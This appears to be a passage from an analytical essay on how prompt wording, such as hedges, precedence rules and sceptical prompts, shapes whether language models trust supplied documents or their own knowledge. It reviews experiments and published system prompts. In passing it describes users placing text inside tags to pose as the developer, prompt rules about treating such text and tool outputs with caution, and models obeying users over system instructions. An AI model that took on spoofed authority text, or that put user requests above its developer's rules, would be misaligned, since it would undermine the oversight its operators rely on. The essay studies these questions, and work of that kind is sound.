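Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, an earlier model from the same developer as GPT-5.5, complied much less often. They told it to ignore everything in the prompt except the question, and to answer from its own belief. When the passage agreed with the answer the model had previously endorsed, the model gave that answer 89.2% of the time. The rate fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted the answer implausibly, and to 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

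Differences in the passages may explain part of the gap, as may differences in the models and question formats. Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence, whereas the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one defensible answer. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), training models to follow instructions made them reject false context much more often when it was a terse substitution, but hardly more often when it was a coherent passage. A rule that protects a model from a one-line error may therefore not protect it from a well-written but false article.

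Sun and colleagues also show that stronger reliance on the context does harm when the task is to use prior knowledge. Adding an explanation to the plausible passages lowered Mistral-7B's score on this task from 18.4% to 6.4%, although it raised the score from 28.5% to 42.2% when the task was to follow the passage. Anything that makes a document more persuasive, including detail that a developer adds to be helpful, makes it harder for the model to follow a rule not to rely on it.

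More forceful wording doesn't reliably help. Changing "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average from 45.7% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%. Both models are small and old, so the result is mainly a reason to test forceful wording before relying on it.

### When a user contradicts the rule

A user may also ask for something that conflicts with a developer's rule. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2026) tested such conflicts using constraints that a program could check, such as a system message requiring at least ten sentences and a user message requiring fewer than five. The six models, all from 2024, followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when given only one. When the two conflicted, they followed the system message on average in only 10% to 46% of cases. Adding "You must always follow this constraint"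 helped most models, but the best result was 64%, for GPT-4o.

The researchers then put both instructions into the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking source's instruction, excluding replies that followed both or neither.

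| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that familiar social hierarchies influence models more than formal roles do. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They balanced the order and assignment of the instructions, so a model that ignored the sources' standing should score about 50%. Qwen's 54% is barely above that, and Claude's 32% is hard to explain as deference to executives. An expert majority was the only cue that clearly influenced all three models. The very low scores in the first column mean that models favoured the user's instruction, which came later and next to the task.

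Later work suggests that the problem persists. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' replies. On simple conflicts between system and user messages, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they preferred replies that obeyed the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also reports that models can give too much weight to the user's request internally. However, judging replies is different from writing them, and these tests concern instructions, not facts. They give developers a reason to test a factual rule with users who dispute it, but they don't show how often the rule will fail.

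### Instructions to check the document

Developers often ask a model to check a document before using it. Lai and Huang tested such a prompt with a true passage and a false passage for each question. In their baseline prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be incorrect and told it to give the answer it believed if the passage contradicted its knowledge. In the checking prompt, they told it to decide whether the passage was sufficient, trustworthy and consistent, then answer from it or abstain. The table shows the results for events before the cutoff.

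| Model | Repeats false answer, baseline | Repeats false answer, checking | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

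The checking prompt made every model worse with both true and false passages. It also contained a precedence rule, which required the model to answer from the passage if the passage seemed sufficient and consistent. A fluent false passage can easily meet that condition, and the model then has to repeat it even if it would have answered correctly without the passage. With true passages, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini gave fewer right answers almost entirely because they abstained.

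Under the checking prompt, all five models repeated false answers more often than they gave right ones from true passages. This may be partly because the false passages stated their answers more directly, since the automatic checks looked only for the presence or absence of the answer strings. GPT-4.1 mini had almost no knowledge of events after the cutoff, yet under the baseline prompt it repeated 94.1% of the false answers about them and gave only 86.6% of the right ones. This doesn't undermine comparisons between prompts, which used the same passages.

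Lai and Huang also used 902 questions about recent events to test a rule to follow the passage without any check. The rule raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from a baseline of 82.3% to 97.3%, while adoption with the checking prompt was 95.6%. Llama 4 Maverick's adoption rose from 90.7% to 96.7% with the rule alone, but was only 79.2% with the checking prompt. The rule raised adoption in all five models tested, and the net effect of the checking prompt depended on how much of that increase the check reversed.

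Another prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On events before the cutoff, all five models repeated fewer false answers, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that a warning paired with a precedence rule need not make models neglect true passages. DeepSeek-V3 knew only 41% of the answers but stayed near 77% accuracy with true passages, so it must have kept using many passages that it could not confirm.

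The same prompt was less useful on recent events. It lowered o4-mini's adoption of false answers by 7.1 points, from 82.3% to 75.2%, but also lowered its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the prompt is worthwhile only when more than about 26% of the passages are false. With a summary that is right 98% of the time, it would lose about 25 right answers per 1,000 items and prevent one or two errors. If repeating a false claim were three times as bad as losing a right answer, the threshold would still be about 10%.

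### Sceptical prompts

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a larger benefit from sceptical prompting in older models. A neutral prompt told models to answer from the passage. A sceptical prompt let them reject the passage if they judged it incorrect or misleading. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions, a standard collection of factual questions.

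| Model | No passage | False passage, neutral | False passage, sceptical | True passage, neutral | True passage, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 48% | 37% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 35% | 44% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 33% | 79% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 58% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 49% | 87% | 90% | 96% |

The sceptical prompt is a confidence-based rule, because it asks the model to overrule the passage only when it has reason to. It greatly helped the three strongest models in the table but made GPT-3.5 worse. A third prompt told models to trust the passage over their own judgement. It reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 5% with false passages and raised it only to 99% with true ones.

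Su and colleagues conclude that scepticism does little harm when the context is reliable, but their questions could hardly have revealed such harm, because GPT-4 answered 92% of them correctly without a passage. Even if it had ignored every true passage, its score would have fallen by only about six points. The sceptical prompt also added two answer options for rejecting the passage, and these may have helped as much as the invitation to doubt it.

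### Rules that lead to "I don't know"

*I Don't Know* tests three certainty-aware prompts. The first tells the model to be honest about its certainty. The second also gives a score for how closely the retrieved text resembles the question, and the third adds similar scores for a draft answer. Across two models, the number of "I don't know" answers rose from 106 with the ordinary prompt to 124, 149 and 142 respectively. The paper reports 240 runs for each prompt, but 30 questions, three texts per question and two models make 180.

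Abstaining more often isn't necessarily more appropriate. When GPT-4.1 received text that fully answered the question, it gave definite answers to 22 of 30 questions under the ordinary prompt and to 12 under the second version. Only six of the 30 questions were about facts, and two of those had no answer. The others were about preferences, morals and the user's opinions, where it is harder to say whether a definite answer would have been wrong.

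The score may have caused some of the caution. The prompt presents it as the model's "overall certainty", but it measures similarity of meaning, which tends to be around 0.5 and reaches 1 only for identical texts. A model could therefore be given a certainty of about 50% for text that settles the question. Nobody has checked this stated reliability against the source's record. The added instructions made the models answer less often but never changed one definite answer into another. Withholding answers helps only if most of those answers would have been wrong.

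### Applying the rule outside the prompt

A developer can also have a program choose between answers instead of asking the model to judge its own confidence. *ClashEval* tested this approach in 2024. The model answers the question twice, once with the document and once without. The program then compares the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in each answer and keeps the answer with the higher average.

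This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on questions where either the document or the model's first answer was right. The raw probabilities were hard to compare because models assign high probabilities to almost any answer they take from a document. Converting each probability to a percentile among answers of the same kind raised accuracy to 75.4%. GPT-4o then followed a wrong document despite a right first answer 10.7% of the time, down from 30.4%, but it kept a wrong first answer despite a right document 8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%. Replacing answers at random until this latter error was equally common gave only 57.5% accuracy, so the procedure did distinguish good documents from bad ones.

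One drawback of percentiles is that both sets run evenly from 0 to 100. If the two ranks were unrelated, the unaided answer would win about half the time, no matter how reliable the documents were. That rate suits a test with many altered documents, but not a summary that is right 98% of the time. A developer would need to shift the threshold to match how often the source has been right.

Wording can produce a weaker version of the same effect. *ClashEval* compares a strict prompt that required GPT-4 to follow the document with a loose one that let it use reasonable judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often overall, and its choice depended more on how confident it had been before seeing the document.

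*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) instead adjusts the model's internal activity. On one set of questions, this raised the share of answers based on prior knowledge from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the opposite adjustment raised the share based on the context from 81.7% to 96.5%. These adjustments enforce a choice of source more strongly, but someone still has to decide which source the model should use.

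### Crossing a hedge with a rule

The *FutureBench* prompts come closest to comparing hedges with rules, but Lai and Huang point out that the prompts' wording, precedence and checking instructions vary together. A cleaner experiment would use four versions of one source note.

| Version | Text above the summary |
|---|---|
| Plain | "News summary, 20 September 2026, compiled by a program from agency reports." |
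| Hedge | The plain note, then "This summary may be inaccurate." |
| Rule | The plain note, then "For events after May 2026, follow the summary. For earlier events, follow what you learned in training." |
| Hedge and rule | The plain note, then the hedge, then the rule |

The experimenter would test each version with the same questions and summaries. Half of the questions would be about recent events and half about older facts, and the summary would be right for half of each group. For the older facts, the experimenter would choose questions where the summary and the model's unaided answer disagree and one of them is right. Published results suggest the following outcomes.

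| Version | Recent event, summary right | Recent event, summary wrong | Older fact, only the model right | Older fact, only the summary right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nearly always right | Nearly always repeats the error | Often repeats the error | Usually right |
| Hedge | Right less often | Repeats fewer errors | Repeats fewer errors | Right less often |
| Rule | Nearly always right | Nearly always repeats the error | Usually right, if the model obeys | Usually wrong |
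| Hedge and rule | Slightly below the rule alone, or well below in some models | Repeats slightly fewer errors | Right most often | Wrong most often |

The predictions for the plain note are based on the models that followed a lone document 98% to 99% of the time. The predictions for the rule combine the rates of about 97% when models were told to follow the passage with the low rates when they were told to use prior knowledge. They depend on a model being able to sort facts by date, which none of these experiments tested. The question about Anna Lind's time in office is a hard case because the model must apply both halves of the rule, taking her resignation date from the summary and her appointment date from training.

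The predictions for the hedge are the least certain because no experiment has tested that sentence on its own. However, prompts against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt answers from both users and trustworthy sources. If the hedge works the same way, it will prevent some errors about Lind but also some correct reports about Peter Holm.

When the note contains both a statement of uncertainty and a precedence rule, the rule may limit the damage by specifying how the model should handle the uncertainty. Lai and Huang's results suggest that this will depend on the model. Replacing a plain rule to follow the passage with the checking prompt lowered adoption by about two points in o4-mini and 17.5 in Llama 4 Maverick.

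The experimenter can measure this protection on recent events that the summary reports correctly. If *A* is the adoption rate for each version, the protection is:

(*A*<sub>hedge and rule</sub> − *A*<sub>rule</sub>) − (*A*<sub>hedge</sub> − *A*<sub>plain</sub>)

Suppose the hedge lowers adoption of correct reports from 98% to 80% without the rule, but only from 97% to 94% with it. The rule reduces the drop from 18 points to 3, which is 15 points of protection. The same calculation for wrong reports would show whether the rule also cancels the hedge's benefit.

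The hedge adds a sentence, so the versions without it need a neutral sentence of the same length to keep the comparison fair. The summaries must keep the same form throughout, because models resist terse errors and coherent ones differently. The answers also need a fixed format. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a comparison that failed because its two prompts produced different formats, and the scoring program handled one better than the other.

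Finally, the experimenter should weight each group of questions by how often it occurs in use. Half of the summaries in the experiment are wrong, which would make almost any warning look valuable. On the news site, 98% of reports about who holds an office are right, so a hedge that loses one correct report in 20 would do more harm than good even if it prevented every error.

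## Observations from deployed systems

Companies that run public assistants have already had to choose how to describe doubtful text to a model, and Anthropic publishes some of the prompts it uses. These prompts are good evidence of what an experienced developer thinks a model needs to know about its sources, but weaker evidence of how the wording affects answers, because Anthropic publishes them without test results.

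### Claims about recent events

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a French documentation page that contains the English prompt of 24 July. In it, Anthropic puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026 and adds a rule for anything later. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information from before the cutoff, mention that it may be outdated, and suggest a web search. If a user makes a claim about later events that Claude can't check, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a prompt from 1 September with the same rule and a cutoff at the end of June.

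Under this precedence rule, neither source overrides the other. If a user wrote that Peter Holm had replaced Anna Lind, Claude would reply that Lind was minister in May and that it couldn't check whether Holm had replaced her. This is better than saying that Lind is still the minister, and it protects users from hoaxes. But the rule treats a rumour the same as a full agency report pasted into the chat, since Claude can't verify either without searching. A model that followed the rule literally would disregard the report.

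The rule covers only Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic does not apply its prompt updates to the API, the interface other companies' programs use to access Claude. The news site's developer would have to write a separate rule.

Anthropic has also added warnings about the model's prior knowledge. The January 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included a warning that current news might have changed since the cutoff. In February, the prompt for Opus 4.6 added an instruction for Claude to say so whenever it was not "absolutely certain" that something it recalled was true and relevant. The Fable 5.1 prompt extends this to any web address, figure, name or fact that Claude cannot verify. The stated purpose of these additions is to make Claude tell the user when it is uncertain, but they could also make it rely more on the text in its context, since a warning about only one source pushes a model towards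 the other.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The two recent prompts contain several hedges and precedence rules, but neither gives a figure for how often a source is right.

| Subject | Key words | Device | Which source Claude should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about events after the cutoff | "neither confirms nor denies" | Precedence rule | Neither, until it can search |
| Anthropic's products | "details may have changed" | Hedge | The prompt, then Anthropic's website |
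| Earlier messages that name a different model | "may still be accurate" | Hedge | Not specified |
| Eating disorder helplines | "instead of NEDA" | Precedence rule | The prompt |
| Publication date of a song or poem | "rather than the person's say-so" | Precedence rule | Its own knowledge, or decline if unsure |
| A file the user mentions | "checks for itself" | Precedence rule | The actual contents of the conversation |
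| Text inside tags in a user's message | "with caution" | Hedge | Not specified |

The helpline rule replaces one outdated fact. NEDA, a US charity, no longer runs its helpline, but many older web pages probably still recommend it. Anthropic gives the old answer, the new one and the reason for the change, so the model doesn't have to work out which part of its prior knowledge is wrong.

The rule about songs gives Claude reason to trust its prior knowledge of a song's date over the user's claim. Claude may reproduce lyrics first published before 1929, so a user who wants newer lyrics has a reason to give a false date. Wrongly reproducing a song is also worse than wrongly refusing. Willison points out that the restrictions on lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. If wrongly reproducing is much worse, the model should require strong evidence before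 it accepts the user's date.

Users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so Claude may see earlier replies that give another model's name or cutoff, and could easily dismiss them as false. Anthropic explains how the mismatch could arise and adds that the messages "may still be accurate". Unlike most hedges, this one is meant to reduce doubt. As with "unlikely" and "a small probability", the direction of the phrase may matter. "May be inaccurate" would also have been true, but would have drawn attention to reasons for rejecting the messages.

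The export-control notice is an exception to the rule about recent events. Under that rule, Opus 5 would neither confirm nor deny the June suspension, but the notice instructs it to confirm the events. This suggests that Anthropic expected the kind of neglect Willison described in an earlier Claude model, which denied that Donald Trump was president.

For that earlier problem, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026 plainly stated the result of the 2024 election and described Trump as "the current president of the United States", with no hedge or source label. Plain wording makes sense when the developer is sure of a fact and the model's training is misleading. But "current" refers to the date when the statement was written. The same part of the prompt tells Claude to acknowledge that what it recalls about elected officials may be outdated, but doesn't specify whether this applies to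 the supplied statement.

Such wording can go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the Opus 4.5 prompt listed Anthropic's products and added, "There are no other Anthropic products." The January version replaced that sentence with a warning that details "may have changed since this prompt was last edited" and added Cowork, a desktop tool, to the list. With the old prompt, a model that trusted it could have told users that Cowork didn't exist. The new wording is a good hedge because it specifies that the information may be out of date and gives the model a reason why.

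### Search results and text inside tags

Anthropic's public prompts contain detailed guidance on when to recommend a web search, but almost none on how much to trust the results. Any such guidance is probably in the prompts for chats with search turned on, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 includes the sentence "When a tool returns results, Claude uses those results to answer." It comes from a passage about finishing tasks, where Anthropic tells Claude not to make users look through the results themselves, so it is about effort more than accuracy. Read alone, it looks like an absolute rule to favour search results, and a model might still treat it as a reason to trust whatever a tool returns. The sentence does not appear in the Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 prompts.

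In its help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic recommends that users review the sources Claude cites from search results and not treat Claude as a "singular source of truth". This advice is useful, but users can only correct errors this way after the model has written its answer. They can open a cited page, but would have trouble noticing a correct page that the model found and ignored.

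Users can put text inside tags, which label a block of a message, and make it look as though it came from Anthropic. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to approach such text with caution "if" it encouraged behaviour that conflicted with Claude's values. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic changed "if" to "especially if", which may have broadened the warning to include text that doesn't encourage such behaviour.

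The older version limits the caution to suspicious instructions. The newer one, read literally, applies some caution to everything inside tags, including an ordinary news article that a user has tagged to show where it begins and ends. The new wording has the same weakness as "This may be inaccurate", because it doesn't specify what to doubt or what a cautious model should do. Anthropic may not have intended to change the meaning, however, and a model may ignore the difference.

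### OpenAI's Model Spec

The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec ranks only instructions, but some of the Spec's wording could also affect how models treat facts. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes an early version from 2024, in which OpenAI assumed that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contained "untrusted data". The precedence rule based on this assumption covered only instructions inside such text. But a model that also took "untrusted" to mean that the facts in such text might be wrong could discount a correct search result just because it came from a tool.

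According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". A false premise, such as that Lind was appointed in 2019, needs correcting, but an unsupported one, such as that Lind resigned in September, may be newer than the model's training data.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Controlled tests of instruction priority give a better idea of how often models follow such rules.

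### Joke posts in search summaries

Google's AI Overviews is the best-known case of deference in a deployed product. It uses the Gemini model to combine a handful of search results into an answer. Shortly after its full release in 2024, it told users to add glue to pizza and eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute the advice to joking Reddit posts and articles from The Onion, a satirical news site, which Gemini apparently treated as factual.

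Almost any language model would have strong prior knowledge that people shouldn't eat rocks, and a satirical article is very weak evidence that they should. Under appropriate reliance, the model should have kept its own answer. It may instead have treated its task as summarising the search results, in which case repeating their content was faithful to the sources. But users wanted advice, and even a summary should have told them that the source was a joke.

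The source label matters more here than any general warning. "Search results may contain errors" would be true of both The Onion and a medical journal. The model could learn from the label "This site publishes satire" that the article was never meant as advice. Reddit is harder to label because it contains both jokes and useful first-hand reports. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that every model they tested trusted Reddit more than the other unreliable sources, sometimes by a wide margin.

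As of July 2025, Google's summaries were still switched off for the queries that had caused the trouble. This prevents the same errors, but also any correct answers the feature might have given to those queries. Only tests on new jokes would show whether the model has become better at recognising them. Confusing reliable information with jokes or rumours was also a common failure of deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes reports from many web pages, according to OpenAI's own account, cited by Ahdritz and Kleiman.

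### Why product histories cannot isolate the effect of wording

None of these cases has a comparison condition. Anthropic added a statement about the election after a model denied that Trump was president, and this probably helped. But no published test compares the model's answers to the same questions with and without the statement, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A single conversation can sometimes show that a prompt influenced an answer. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a user asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, the model offered a skateboarding axolotl in almost the same words. The match is too unusual to plausibly be a coincidence. The effect of a hedge is much harder to detect this way, because a hedge changes how often a model relies on a source, and a single cautious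 answer might have been just as cautious without it.

Public complaints are also a biased sample. People share screenshots of a recommendation to put glue on pizza, but rarely of an accurate summary, so complaints can't show how often a system fails. They probably also underrepresent neglect of correct sources. If a model ignores a correct report about Peter Holm and advises the reader to check an official website, the answer is dull, and the reader may never learn that the model had the right information.

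Prompts and models often change together. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic released a new model and changed the prompt's rules on lyrics, drawings, drugs and abusive users, according to Willison's published summary of the changes. If the newer model relied on sources differently, the cause could be its training, any of those edits, or an unpublished part of the prompt. Notices about past events have a similar problem. The export-control notice is missing from the Fable 5.1 prompt, but that model's knowledge extends to the end of June, so it may have learned about the suspension in training.

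Updates to an existing model's prompt make better comparisons. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.5 prompt in January 2026 without releasing a new model, though it changed several passages at once. An experimenter could change a single phrase through the API, where users can write their own system prompts. For example, the experimenter could put correct and incorrect news summaries inside tags and give the same model two versions of the caution about tags, one with "if" and the other with "especially if". The experimenter could then compare how often the model adopts the summaries' claims under each version.
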